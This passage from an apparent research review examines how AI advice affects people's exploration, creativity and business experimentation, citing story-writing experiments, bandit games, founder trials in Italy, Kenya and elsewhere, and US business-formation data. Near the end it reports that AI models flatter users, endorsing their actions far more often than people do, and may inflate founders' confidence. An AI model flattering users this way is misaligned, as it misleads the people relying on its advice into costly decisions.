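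Everyone would first study one greenhouse alone, which gives U0. Over the next few weeks they would study several more, one group without AI, another with an ordinary assistant, and a third with an assistant that asks for the participant's own plan before helping. In one greenhouse, both assistants would confidently suggest a wrong rule, to see who checks it. At the end, everyone would study one new greenhouse without AI, which gives U1, and both AI groups would also study another new one with their assistant, which gives A1. The researchers would randomize the order of these two tests and repeat the unaided one a few months later.

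The earlier trials suggest some precautions. Participants should earn real money for finding the rule and be free to stop when they like, since people with AI may be tempted to stop early. Researchers should supervise the unaided tests and exclude people only for reasons that arose before anyone got AI.

A good AI system would probably solve such a greenhouse at once, so A1 would measure the AI more than the participant, and U1 would be the more useful score. But a high U1 might only mean that someone is good at greenhouse puzzles. Before relying on it, researchers would have to check whether shopkeepers who do well on the task also run better trials in their own shops. Choosing one of three greenhouses is also much easier than choosing a question in real life, where a shopkeeper first has to notice that there is something to ask.

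## Experiments on how widely people search with AI

Exploration means trying options whose payoff is unknown instead of repeating the best one found so far. A shopkeeper may plan fair trials and read the results correctly but still explore little, because she only tries things that resemble what she already sells. Psychologists and economists study exploration with simple games of repeated choice, and some have added AI advisers to these games. Other researchers compare the stories, product ideas and hypotheses that people produce with and without AI.

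### Exploring or repeating

Suppose the shopkeeper can display one plant in her window each day, either a cactus or a pot of herbs. One sells on 75% of the days it's displayed and the other on 25%, but she doesn't know which is which. To find out, she alternates them and compares each pair of days. In 56% of pairs only the better plant sells, in 6% only the worse one does, and in the rest both sell or neither does.

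A hasty shopkeeper would stop testing after the first pair in which only one plant sold, and display that plant from then on. She would choose correctly 90% of the time. A patient shopkeeper would test until one plant had won two more pairs than the other, and would choose correctly almost 99% of the time. In a season of 100 days, the hasty shopkeeper would sell about 69 plants on average and the patient one about 72. In a season of 10 days, the hasty one would sell more, 6.4 plants against 5.8, because the patient one would spend most of the season testing.

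More exploration is therefore not always better. It helps when people have plenty of time left to use what they learn. Researchers who measure only how much people explore can't tell whether that is too little or too much.

### Measuring breadth

Three measures are common:

- The share of untested options that someone tries. If a shop could stock 20 new products and the owner tries 3, the share is 15%. In games with only a few options, researchers often count how many times people switch between them.
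- The distance between successive attempts. Moving from cacti to ferns is a small step, while moving from cacti to bicycle repairs is a large one.
- The similarity of ideas across people, which describes a group.

To compare ideas, researchers usually have a program turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each pair of texts then gets a similarity score from 0 to 1, as in the ecologists' formula, and a group's diversity is often one minus the average score across all pairs.

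One measure can rise while another falls. In the earlier example of a region whose AI advisers gave similar answers, more shopkeepers tried something new, but as a group they tested fewer different products.

### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, ran an experiment that much of the later work builds on. They asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. About a third wrote alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one short story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories before learning that some of the writers could use AI.

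Readers rated stories by writers with access to five AI-generated ideas 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by people who wrote alone. Usefulness here meant how suitable and publishable a story was. Writers who had done badly on a separate creativity test gained the most, and those who had done best gained hardly anything. Writers with AI did not rate their own stories any higher than those without it, so a survey of writers would have missed the improvement.

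The stories also became more similar to others in the same group, by 0.87 points out of 100 with one AI idea and 0.72 with up to five. These increases were about a tenth of the 8.1-point range in scores among stories written without AI, though this is a rough comparison because a range depends on the most extreme stories. Everyone with the same topic got ideas from the same fixed request to GPT-4, which probably made the stories more alike than if people had written their own requests. On the other hand, the writers couldn't paste the AI's text into their stories, as many people would at home.

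### How everyone can gain while the group narrows

Suppose ten shopkeepers each look for a new product to try. Without AI, they come up with seven distinct ideas between them, each with a 10% chance of success. With AI, they come up with only three distinct ideas, but each has a 20% chance. Suppose also that an idea works either in every shop or in none.

Each shopkeeper has then doubled her chance of success. But the chance that at least one idea works has fallen slightly, from 52% to 49%, because the group is now trying three different ideas instead of seven. The group's chance improves only if AI raises each idea's chance to about 22% or more. The group's chance matters most if shopkeepers can copy one another's successes, since one good idea is then enough for everybody.

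A shopkeeper who went back to her own idea would cut her trial's chance of success from 20% to 10%. But if nobody else had the same idea, she would raise the chance that somebody in the group succeeds from 49% to 54%. Doshi and Hauser compare the writers' position to a social dilemma, in which each person does better by using AI but the group loses variety.

They compared groups in which everybody or nobody could get AI ideas, but most real groups are mixed. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for these. If a share x of people use AI, the group's diversity is

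(1 − x)²H + 2x(1 − x)M + x²A,

where H is the average difference between two answers written without AI, A the difference between two answers written with it, and M the difference between one of each. If H is 0.6, M is 0.55 and A is 0.3, diversity falls from 0.6 to 0.5 when half the people use AI, and to 0.3 when all of them do. The second half of users does twice as much damage as the first, so early studies of a new tool could easily understate the eventual narrowing.

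Partial adoption of AI can also raise diversity. If AI answers are varied and unlike what people write alone, with A at 0.55 and M at 0.7, diversity rises to 0.64 at half adoption, then falls to 0.55 at full adoption. Nguyen and colleagues found several curves that peak in the middle like this, but they produced them by mixing answers from separate groups, not by observing a population take up AI.

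### Which part of the work the AI does

Nguyen and colleagues collected stories and scientific hypotheses from people who worked with AI in different ways. One task was to explain why the stars might be vanishing one by one. Sample answers from people included an artist rubbing them out, a passing cloud and aliens draining their energy. Three AI answers all involved some form of dark matter drifting across the galaxy.

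Diversity fell most when the researchers used the AI's own answers to represent people who just copy the AI. These answers also brought the largest gains in rated quality and saved the most time, so people have good reason to copy them. When the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the answers, hypotheses were more varied than those from people working alone, but stories were slightly less varied. Using five different models and a range of personas also preserved more diversity in most settings.

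*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) seems to contradict this. In the experiment, people wrote metaphors and short explanations of them. The metaphors became more alike when AI suggested them, but not when people thought of their own and AI only helped with the explanation. Readers still rated writers who got their ideas from AI as more creative.

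The results differ partly because the researchers compared different text. Dong and Yakura's main result covers the metaphors alone. When they included the explanations, the answers that AI had only polished also became more alike. Nguyen and colleagues compared whole answers, so a shared AI writing style counted as similarity. Dong and Yakura's main comparison is more relevant to someone choosing what to sell, because the similarity of the ideas matters far more than the similarity of the prose.

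An assistant can also ask questions instead of offering suggestions. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas were more varied after an AI questioned them than before. Suggestions narrowed people's ideas in one task but not in another, which was to think of products.

### How similar AI answers are

Switching to another company's AI model may add little variety to what people explore. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests based on what real users had asked, collecting 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.82.

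Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, pointed out that a similarity score of 0.8 means little without a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with the score for answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. But answers to the same request have more in common, even when their ideas differ. For example, a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief share a topic, a length and a tone. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the typical score was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8.

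Some of the sameness is real, since the pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as that. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 750 metaphors for time, about 80% involved a river. But a river is a very old human metaphor for time, and nobody knows how many people would choose it today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

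They also found that some rewordings of the request, such as asking for something other than what most models would say, lowered the share of answers with the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers they couldn't classify. The number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. A shopkeeper who asks for unusual suggestions may therefore be offered houseplants less often without being offered many more kinds of product.

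### Advice on what to try next

Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, studied advice in a game where people could learn from each choice before making the next. Danwitz, Dvorak and colleagues (2025) later published the study in a journal. Each game consisted of 70 choices among ten boxes that paid different numbers of points on average. People played three games alone, then three more either alone again or with an adviser.

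The adviser was a learning algorithm rather than a chatbot. It gave each box a score equal to its expected payoff plus φ times the uncertainty about that payoff, and recommended the box with the highest score. Suppose a familiar box has an expected payoff of 60 and an uncertainty of 2, while an untested box has an expected payoff of 50 and an uncertainty of 10. With φ at 0.4, the scores are 60.8 and 54, so the adviser recommends the familiar box. With φ at 3.3, the scores are 66.6 and 83, so it recommends the untested box.

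| Adviser | Switches per game | Average points per choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3 | 58.9 |
| Cautious (φ = 0.4) | 14.6 | 60.4 |
| Balanced (φ = 1.4) | 16.7 | 60.8 |
| Exploratory (φ = 3.3) | 26.0 | 60.0 |

People with the cautious adviser switched boxes a third less often than people without advice, and earned more. This adviser probably just prevented some aimless switching, but it would seem to harm exploration if switches were the only measure. The differences in points between the three advisers were small enough to be due to chance. However, the boxes' average payoffs never changed during a game. In a real market, someone who stops checking the alternatives may not notice when one of them becomes the best.

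People followed the exploratory adviser much less often than the other two. Bao and colleagues suggest that people take consistent advice as a sign of expertise. Komura and Yamada (2026), in *Deepening ideas vs. exploring new ones*, found a similar preference among 148 people who took turns with an AI to brainstorm ways to increase a café's sales. One version of the AI developed ideas that had already been proposed, and the other tried to broaden the range of ideas. People trusted the deepening version more, adopted more of its ideas, and found its behaviour easier to understand.

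This finding suggests that a company that adjusts its assistant until users accept as many suggestions as possible could end up with one that rarely proposes anything unfamiliar. It doesn't show that deepening would sell more coffee, because trust and adoption don't measure whether an idea works.

Chatbots may also explore too little when they make the choices themselves. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three models from 2025 play games of 100 choices between two options. When both options paid off 25% of the time, the models at their most predictable settings picked one option at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of games. People in an earlier study had split their choices about evenly.

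When one option gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, as in the shopkeeper's window, the models' best averages were about 73 or 74 rewards, close to the 75 expected from always choosing the better option. The models hardly ever rechecked the other option. These scores overstate their ability to find the better option, because they nearly always began with the option listed first, which was also the better one. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether people who take a model's advice become equally rigid.

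Users who let an AI do the whole search may not see how narrow it was. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, most AI shopping agents contacted only a few businesses even when they had a longer list.

### Whether a wider search finds anything better

Most of these studies measure how varied ideas are, and some have readers rate them. Few check whether the more varied set contained a better idea. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) came closer by asking college-age Americans which products they would buy. The study compared 200 ideas that business students had produced in 2021 with 200 from GPT-4, all for products that college students could buy for $50 or less.

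The students' ideas had a diversity of 0.77, compared with just under 0.6 for GPT-4's. Rewriting all the ideas in the same style removed only 10% to 20% of the gap, so most of it came from the products themselves. Mixing ideas from four companies' models raised diversity to 0.76. But 35 of the 40 ideas that people were most willing to buy came from GPT-4, and the further a student's idea was from the nearest AI idea, the less people wanted to buy it. Judged by willingness to buy, the students' wider search mostly turned up worse products. People may find it hard to judge an unfamiliar product from a paragraph, though, and they may not buy what they say they would.

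Narrowing a search can even help when the score is objective. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes a wildfire-fighting game in which an AI limited people's choice of actions. At the best setting, players with this help scored about 30% higher than people playing alone and 2% higher than the AI alone. But in *Domain Experts are Essential for Creativity in the Algorithmic Age* (2025), Lazar, Lifshitz and colleagues found that experts produced 11% more creative solutions with search tools designed to bring up diverse information, and did no better than novices with standard search tools.

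In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) measured how widely groups searched and what they found. Players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass", and scored higher the closer their guess was in meaning. Each player made ten guesses and passed the best one to the next player, for ten rounds. Groups were made up of people, copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, or both. In other games, one person played all ten rounds alone.

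The mixed groups did best, with an average top score per round of 83.5, compared with 69.4 for the AI groups. The mixed groups' guesses were about as varied as those of the human groups. When the hidden word was "compass", the AI groups got stuck guessing things such as musical instruments. People's more scattered guesses seem to have helped the AI get unstuck in such cases. Combining two different AI models didn't help nearly as much.

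The AI scored clearly better on its turns in mixed groups, while people's scores rose only slightly, possibly by chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people help AI search than that AI helps people. The best guess in a whole game averaged 120 in mixed groups and 113 in all-human groups, a gap well within the margin of error. Only 28 people played in the mixed groups, and a stronger model might not get stuck so easily. Players also got an exact score after every guess, while a shopkeeper waits eight weeks for a sales figure that depends partly on the weather.

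The simulated greenhouse could be a harder test if it had more switches and groups of ten people shared their results. Researchers could then compare how many different settings each group tried with the best harvest it found. They could also change the hidden rule halfway through to see who was still checking it.

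## Field trials with entrepreneurs

Founders of new businesses choose their own questions and bear the losses when they fail, which players of laboratory games rarely do. A founder's work is largely a series of costly tests. The founder suspects that certain people would buy a product, spends money to find out, and then decides whether to continue, change the plan or stop. Researchers can observe these decisions as they happen, and later sales give some idea of how good they were.

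Many founders test their ideas badly or not at all. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) cites a large survey in which entrepreneurs often skipped even the cheapest ways to find out what their ideas were worth. Before ChatGPT came out, researchers had begun to study whether founders can learn to test ideas better, and their methods are useful for judging how AI affects that ability.

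### Teaching founders to test ideas

The first trial began in Milan in 2016 with 116 startups. All the firms got ten training sessions on how to gather market feedback and judge whether an idea was feasible (Gambardella, Camuffo and Cordova, 2017, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making*). The researchers taught about half of the firms, chosen at random, to work like scientists by predicting how an idea would perform and rigorously testing the prediction. The others followed their own intuition.

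Camuffo and colleagues later combined this trial with three more, covering 759 firms in total. In each trial, the same instructors taught both groups the same tools, at separate times. One tool was the business model canvas, a one-page chart of elements such as a firm's customers and costs. The comparison group filled it in and discussed it. The scientific group also had to explain why the parts should work together and derive predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

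A founder in the London trial sold consumer electronics. He reasoned that his customers didn't understand technology and only wanted their problem solved, so he should advertise solutions instead of products. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices. They sold much better than the cards he advertised in the usual way. (This was a fair test only if the two sets of cards would otherwise have sold equally well.)

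To measure how scientifically founders worked, research assistants phoned them about every four weeks and asked open questions about their decisions. The assistants rated the answers on 16 items covering the founder's theory, hypotheses, tests and evaluation of results, and gave an overall score from 0 to 5. Founders didn't know about the scoring, so they couldn't easily aim for a high mark. But the trained founders had learned the vocabulary of science, and some may have sounded more scientific than they were.

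The table gives the difference that the scientific training made in each trial.

| Trial | Firms | Score (0–5) | Share that stopped (percentage points) | Major pivots per firm | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +0.58 | +3.5 | +0.26 | +€10,800 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +0.20 | +9.6 | +0.01 | +€1,500 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +0.30 | +15.8 | −0.47 | +€3,300 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +0.32 | +9.7 | −0.04 | +€12,200 |
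| All four | 759 | +0.32 | +9.8 | −0.05 | +€7,000 |

Many of the single-trial figures could easily be due to chance, so the bottom row deserves the most weight. The average score was 2.2, and the training raised it by about a quarter of the spread between founders, a modest change for a course of several weeks with experienced mentors.

The score works better for comparing randomly assigned groups than for ranking individual founders. Camuffo and colleagues estimate that one extra point makes a founder 28 percentage points more likely to stop, but the estimate assumes that the training affected decisions only by making founders more scientific. In the raw data, founders with high scores were no more likely to stop than those with low scores. This may be because founders who keep going have more tests to describe on the phone, which would raise their scores.

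### Why more pivots are not better

A pivot is a major change that a venture makes to its product, customers or business model after learning something. Camuffo and colleagues counted only radical pivots, meaning major changes to what a firm offered or to whom. In the first trial, 49% of the trained founders pivoted at least once, compared with 21% of the others, according to Innovation Growth Lab, which helped fund the research. From this result alone, a reader might conclude that good experimenters pivot more.

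The larger sample doesn't support that conclusion. Of all 759 firms, 59% never pivoted radically, 24% did so once, 11% twice and 6% more often. The training raised the share that pivoted exactly once by 8.3 percentage points and cut the share that pivoted more than twice by 3.7 points, but it hardly changed the average number of pivots. The researchers couldn't have noticed this pattern in the first trial because few firms in it had pivoted more than once.

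An average can hide such a difference. Suppose that in one group of ten founders, eight never change their plans and two change them four times each. In another group of ten, eight change their plans once and two never do. Both groups average 0.8 pivots per founder, but the first consists of stubborn and restless people, while most of the second may have learned something and acted on it.

Camuffo and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. After each test, a founder estimates the chance that her idea will succeed. If the chance is above a threshold, she commits to the idea. If it is below, she considers the next idea she could try and pivots if she expects its chance to be above the threshold. Otherwise she stops.

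Suppose the shopkeeper's threshold is 50%. After eight weeks she gives houseplants a 40% chance and a bicycle repair bench a 60% chance, so she pivots to the bench. Scientific training could change this decision in two ways. It might help her search more efficiently, so that her next idea is better and she needs fewer attempts. It might also make her more doubtful. If she raises her threshold to 65%, neither idea meets it, and she stops.

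On this account, efficient search explains why trained founders made a few pivots instead of none or many, and doubt explains why more of them stopped. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers built the model to fit results they already had.

A founder who drops a bad idea saves money and time for a better one, so stopping can be a success. The trained founders also stopped about 2.7 weeks sooner. But we can't tell from the number who stopped whether they had good reasons. Suppose that 30 of 100 founders have ideas that would work, and training persuades ten more founders to stop. The training helped if all ten had bad ideas, but if they are typical of the group, about three of them gave up ideas that would have worked.

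Average revenue rose even though more firms had stopped, which is some evidence that the training didn't mainly lead firms to abandon good ideas. This evidence is weak because a few firms earned most of the money. The average was about €16,000, but many firms earned nothing and one earned almost €1.5 million. The researchers followed firms for at most 16 months, and for only nine months in London, so they would have missed any idea that needed longer to pay off.

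Researchers could judge decisions more directly by having founders write down beforehand what result would make them stop. The shopkeeper, for example, could write that she would drop the plants if they earned less than the £700 the paint used to bring in, and anyone could later check whether she did. Pivots need similar scrutiny. *The theory based view and strategic pivots* (Valentine et al., 2024) drew on more than 1,600 interviews with 261 London entrepreneurs. It examined what prompted each pivot and how clear and coherent it was, as well as how often and how radically founders pivoted.

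### An AI adviser in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave AI advice to people who already ran small businesses. They recruited 640 owners across Kenya through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. About half got a WhatsApp adviser, built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, that answered each question with three to five suggestions suited to a business with little money. The rest got business guides, which earlier research had found to have almost no effect. Only one owner mentioned a guide when describing changes to the business.

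Over the next two months, the adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue and profits. The true average effect could plausibly be anything from a small loss to a modest gain. But the final version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the adviser lowered revenue and profits by nearly 10% for owners who had been performing below the median before the trial, and may have raised them by over 15% for those above it. The evidence for the loss is stronger, since the gain narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

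This is the opposite of what happened in many experiments on narrower tasks, such as Doshi and Hauser's stories, where the weakest participants gained the most. Otis and colleagues therefore looked for where the two groups of owners began to differ. Both had asked about similar topics, and a computer model used to distinguish weak owners from strong ones by their messages did no better than guessing. Both received similar advice, averaging about two dozen suggestions per owner, and were about equally likely to change something because of it.

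Weak and strong owners followed different advice. When describing recent changes to their businesses, 41% of weak owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising. The share was about 12 percentage points higher among weak owners with the adviser, as Otis and colleagues report in the online appendix. Strong owners showed no such increase and tended to describe more specific changes, such as stocking a car-wash detergent that customers wanted, renting out gaming accessories, or finding another source of power for blackouts.

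A discount can reduce profit even if it raises sales. Suppose the shopkeeper sells 100 plants a week at £6 each, and each costs her £4, so she makes £200. If she cuts the price by 10%, she makes only £1.40 per plant and has to sell 143 of them, or 43% more, to earn the same. She may not work this out if the adviser only tells her that discounts attract customers.

The same mix of good and bad advice can therefore help one person and hurt another. Suppose two in five suggestions would raise an owner's profits by 15% and the other three would lower them by 10%. An owner who picks one at random can expect no change. An owner who picks a good one 80% of the time can expect a 10% gain, while one who picks a good one only 20% of the time, perhaps because the bad ones look easier, can expect a 5% loss.

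Something about the owners acted as what Sen calls a conversion factor. Judgement is probably part of the explanation, but the researchers sorted owners by past revenue and profits, which also depend on savings, location and luck. An owner with spare cash can stock a new detergent, while one without it may have little choice but to cut prices. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could randomly give some low-performing owners training in how to choose and test advice, and give others a small grant.

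The evidence for why the groups diverged is also weaker than the evidence that they did. The researchers did not assign discounts at random, and they searched the owners' descriptions for explanations after seeing the results. A fall in profits over two months might even reflect useful experiments, if owners learned from a failed discount and did better the following year. The adviser had no clear effect in either direction on a survey index of innovation, so there is no sign that it made owners experiment more.

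It is also unclear how many of the owners already used AI. According to the appendix, 38% of those without the adviser had been using ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an account of the same trial written for managers, reports that 80% of participants had never used ChatGPT or anything like it. The two figures can't both be right. If the 38% figure is correct, the trial partly compared one chatbot with another and may have understated the effects of AI advice, good or bad.

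### Examples of how to use AI

If owners differ in how well they use the same AI, showing them what others have done with it may help. Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning tested this with 515 startups from around the world in *Mapping AI into Production* (2026). All the firms took part in an online programme that began in September 2025, and all got AI models, usage credits and technical training.

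The researchers randomly assigned one group to study examples of how other firms had reorganized their work around AI, and the other to attend workshops on ordinary good practice for startups. In one example, which Nielsen describes in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, a founder feeds a product description to several AI coding tools at once and builds three versions of the product. She shows the best one to users, rebuilds it during the call and tests it again.

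The firms that saw the examples found an average of 8.8 uses for AI, 44% more than the other firms' 6.1. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for outside capital was 39.5% lower, and their demand for labour was about the same.

These are large effects for some workshops, especially given what the comparison group was learning. According to Nielsen, that group's workshops covered hypothesis-driven development and how to design tests of an idea, which is close to what the scientific group learned in the Italian trials. The examples seem to have helped founders beyond what such lessons could, at least over a few months.

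The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so the average gain is a poor guide to what a typical firm gained. If nine firms each earn $1,000 and a tenth earns $11,000, their total revenue is $20,000. If the tenth firm earned $29,000 instead, the total would be $38,000, or 1.9 times as much, though the other nine would have gained nothing. The real results were less extreme because more firms won customers, but a founder who joined such a programme shouldn't expect to double her revenue.

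In Kenya, the owners who might have gained were already ahead. Nielsen reports that gains among the startups were not strongly concentrated in firms that were ahead at the start or whose founders had technical training. The programme may have helped founders with the best ideas, whom nobody could have identified in advance.

Some of the other results are less impressive than they look. Kim, Kim and Koning's plan for the trial, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), counts the AI uses that firms report, and founders who have just spent weeks looking at examples will probably notice and report more. The count also includes uses that don't test anything, such as having AI write a firm's invoices.

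The plan also defined demand for capital as the investment founders expected to need, not the amount they raised. If AI made their trials cheaper, they could afford more failures with the same money, which would be a gain in the ability to experiment. But they may have needed less from investors because customers were already paying them. The examples may also have influenced founders' answers, since one featured a company that put off raising money until late in its development.

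The researchers planned to record, as a yes or no, whether each venture had pivoted by the end of the programme. That would have missed much of what Camuffo and colleagues found, because a firm that pivoted once would be recorded the same way as a firm that pivoted five times. The researchers also planned to check which firms were still operating after six months, but survival is a poor measure of good experimentation because stopping can be a success.

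### Cheaper tests and harder decisions

Neither AI trial directly measured how well founders tested their ideas, so explaining the trials' results depends partly on other research. In *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship*, Lu, Zhao and Zheng (2026) reviewed 112 articles and sorted AI's effects into empowerment, which expands what an entrepreneur can do, and entrapment, which restricts or erodes it. Many of the articles are about people in other kinds of work, so some effects may differ for founders.

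AI can help entrepreneurs experiment more. Lu and colleagues cite a study of nine startups in which AI lowered the cost of experiments and shortened the time from idea to test, so firms could run several tests at once. People without technical skills can also use AI to turn an idea into a simple digital prototype that customers can try.

Evidence from an earlier technology, A/B testing, suggests that cheaper tests can be valuable. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and compares how they respond. *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* reports that startups that adopted such tests performed 30% to 100% better after a year. They developed more new products and dropped bad ideas faster. But companies chose whether to adopt the tests, and better-run companies may have been more eager to do so.

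AI can entrap founders by giving them more information than they can digest. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who evaluated startups with AI felt more overloaded. An overloaded founder may fall back on intuition, or put off choosing among a long list of possibilities.

Overlooking good results can cancel out the benefit of cheaper tests. Suppose the shopkeeper can risk £10,000, each test costs £2,000, and each has a 20% chance of finding a product that would work. She can afford five tests, which give her a 67% chance of finding at least one such product. If AI cuts the cost of a test to £1,250, she can afford eight, and her chance rises to 83%. But if she has so much data that she overlooks half of the products that work, her chance falls to 57%, lower than it was without AI. Someone who counted only her tests would see an increase from five to eight and miss this decline.

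AI can also make a founder too sure of herself. According to Lu and colleagues, research links AI use to entrepreneurs' greater confidence in their ability to start a business. Some of this confidence may come from flattery. In one study, 11 AI models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. A founder who asks why her app will succeed is likely to get a list of reasons. The list may look like careful analysis because it is detailed and well organized. In one study of problem-solving, people accepted more than half of the AI's wrong solutions as correct.

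Flattery of this kind would work against the doubt that scientific training seems to encourage. If the shopkeeper's threshold is 50% and her honest estimate for houseplants is 40%, she should pivot or stop. If an adviser's flattery raises her estimate to 55%, she will commit instead. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing how often and how soon founders with different advisers abandon their ideas. If fewer founders stop with a flattering adviser than with a critical one, that might look like persistence in the company's statistics. To find out whether it is persistence, the researchers would have to include some hopeless ideas, like the greenhouses with no rule to find.

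How people use AI also matters. A founder could ask the adviser to list the ways her plan might fail, or to help her write down a prediction before the results come in. The Kenyan owners could have tried each suggestion on a small scale first. If the advice is bad, the shopkeeper loses a few pounds by discounting one shelf for two weeks, but much more by discounting the whole shop without checking what happens.

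### Founders without the AI

No field trial has measured whether founders still test their ideas well once the AI is gone. Otis and colleagues gave the Kenyan owners unlimited use of the adviser and measured business performance, which depends on what the owners can do with the AI's help. The plan for the startup trial doesn't include a test without AI either. A firm could earn 1.9 times as much whether its founder became better at designing tests, became worse, or stayed the same.

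Few founders would agree to run a real business without AI for a month to help with a study, so researchers can't simply copy the trials that take the assistant away from students and programmers. It might be better to give each founder the records of an unfamiliar business in a supervised room without AI. She would say what she thought the problem was, plan the next test, interpret some results and decide whether to continue, pivot or stop. Trained interviewers could then score her reasoning on the 16 items that Camuffo and colleagues used. Every founder would also need to do this once before the trial.

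A comparison group that doesn't use AI may be hard to find. Lu and colleagues cite a survey in which 47% of people who started businesses in 2024 used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier. Researchers could instead randomize the kind of AI adviser, as in the proposed greenhouse trial, and give some founders one that prompts them for their own prediction before offering advice.

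The Italian and British trials offer a rough standard for judging the results. Those founders also had temporary help, from human instructors, and the researchers interviewed them for months after the course began. Over that period, their scores averaged about 0.3 points higher than those of founders who took the ordinary course. If an AI adviser left founders 0.3 points better after its removal, it would have taught them about as much as a good instructor does.

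## Records of new firms, products and research

The field trials each followed a few hundred founders who had signed up for a study. Tax offices, product websites and databases of scientific papers hold records of millions of attempts by people outside those trials. These records can show whether people are trying more things than they used to, but they rarely show who used AI and almost never show what anyone learned.

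### Applications and payrolls in the United States

Americans who plan to hire staff must apply to the Internal Revenue Service for an Employer Identification Number, and many who plan to work alone do too. The US Census Bureau counts these applications every month in its Business Formation Statistics, leaving out some that aren't for new businesses, such as those for estates and trusts. It also projects how many of the month's applications will lead to a business with a payroll within four quarters, using a statistical model of how likely each one is to do so.

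People filed 501,609 business applications in October 2026, after seasonal adjustment, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release*. The Bureau projects that 27,867 of them, or about 5.6%, will lead to a payroll.

| Month of application | Applications | Projected to have a payroll within four quarters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, monthly average | 289,926 | 26,395 | 9.1% |
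| October 2021 | 432,101 | 31,831 | 7.4% |
| February 2026 | 496,443 | 28,994 | 5.8% |
| October 2026 | 501,609 | 27,867 | 5.6% |

The first row averages four quarterly releases from the Census Bureau (2019), and the second comes from a later release (Census Bureau (2021)). The Bureau has since revised its data, so small differences between the rows mean little, but the main pattern is too large for the revisions to affect it much. Applications were 73% higher in October 2026 than in 2019, while projected employers were only about 6% higher.

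Even that 6% is partly a forecast, because the Bureau has to wait for payroll records before it can count the employers that actually appeared. By November 2026 it had counted them only for applications filed up to the end of 2023. *Business Formations Within Four Quarters*, a series on the St. Louis Fed's data service, FRED, shows 24,745 new employers from an average month's applications in late 2022 and 23,974 a year later, so the number fell slightly in ChatGPT's first year. The forecasting model could also become inaccurate if AI changes which applicants go on to hire, and nobody would find out for a couple of years.

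The falling share doesn't mean that more experiments fail, because a business counts as a formation only if it owes payroll tax. A woman who runs a profitable online shop alone, with an AI adviser instead of an assistant, is never counted. Neither is someone who found out in a week that her idea wouldn't sell, or someone who applied and then did nothing. If AI helps people manage without employees, the share could fall while more businesses succeed.

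The Bureau also publishes a series of "high-propensity" applications, which are more likely to lead to a payroll, for example because the applicant has named a date for paying the first wages. In the release for January 2026, the Bureau removed applications associated with internet sales from this series and from the one for corporations, after reviewing which characteristics predict hiring, according to its *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026). It recalculated both series back to 2004.

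Comparing an old press release with a new one could therefore show a decline that is partly due to the change of definition. High-propensity applications were 37% of all applications in the first quarter of 2020 under the old definition (Census Bureau (2020)), and 29% in February 2026 under the new one. A fair comparison needs the recalculated figures for both dates.

In its notice, the Bureau didn't mention any such change to the series for applicants who plan to pay wages. These applicants filed about 36,600 applications a month in early 2020 and 38,200 in February 2026, a rise of less than 5%, while total applications rose by 77%. Nearly all of the growth came from applicants who gave no date for paying wages.

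### Why the rise can't simply be credited to AI

About two thirds of the increase between 2019 and October 2026 had already happened by October 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. The pandemic is the most likely cause of that early increase. Many people lost their jobs, got relief payments or started to shop online, and any of these could have led someone to start selling things from home.

The later part of the increase is harder to attribute to causes other than AI. *Application Accepted*, by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, describes a second surge (O'Trakoun, 2026). Weekly applications had dropped to about 80,000 at the start of 2025, then climbed to nearly 130,000 by December. The timing is consistent with an effect from AI, since tools that can build a website or a simple app improved a great deal that year.

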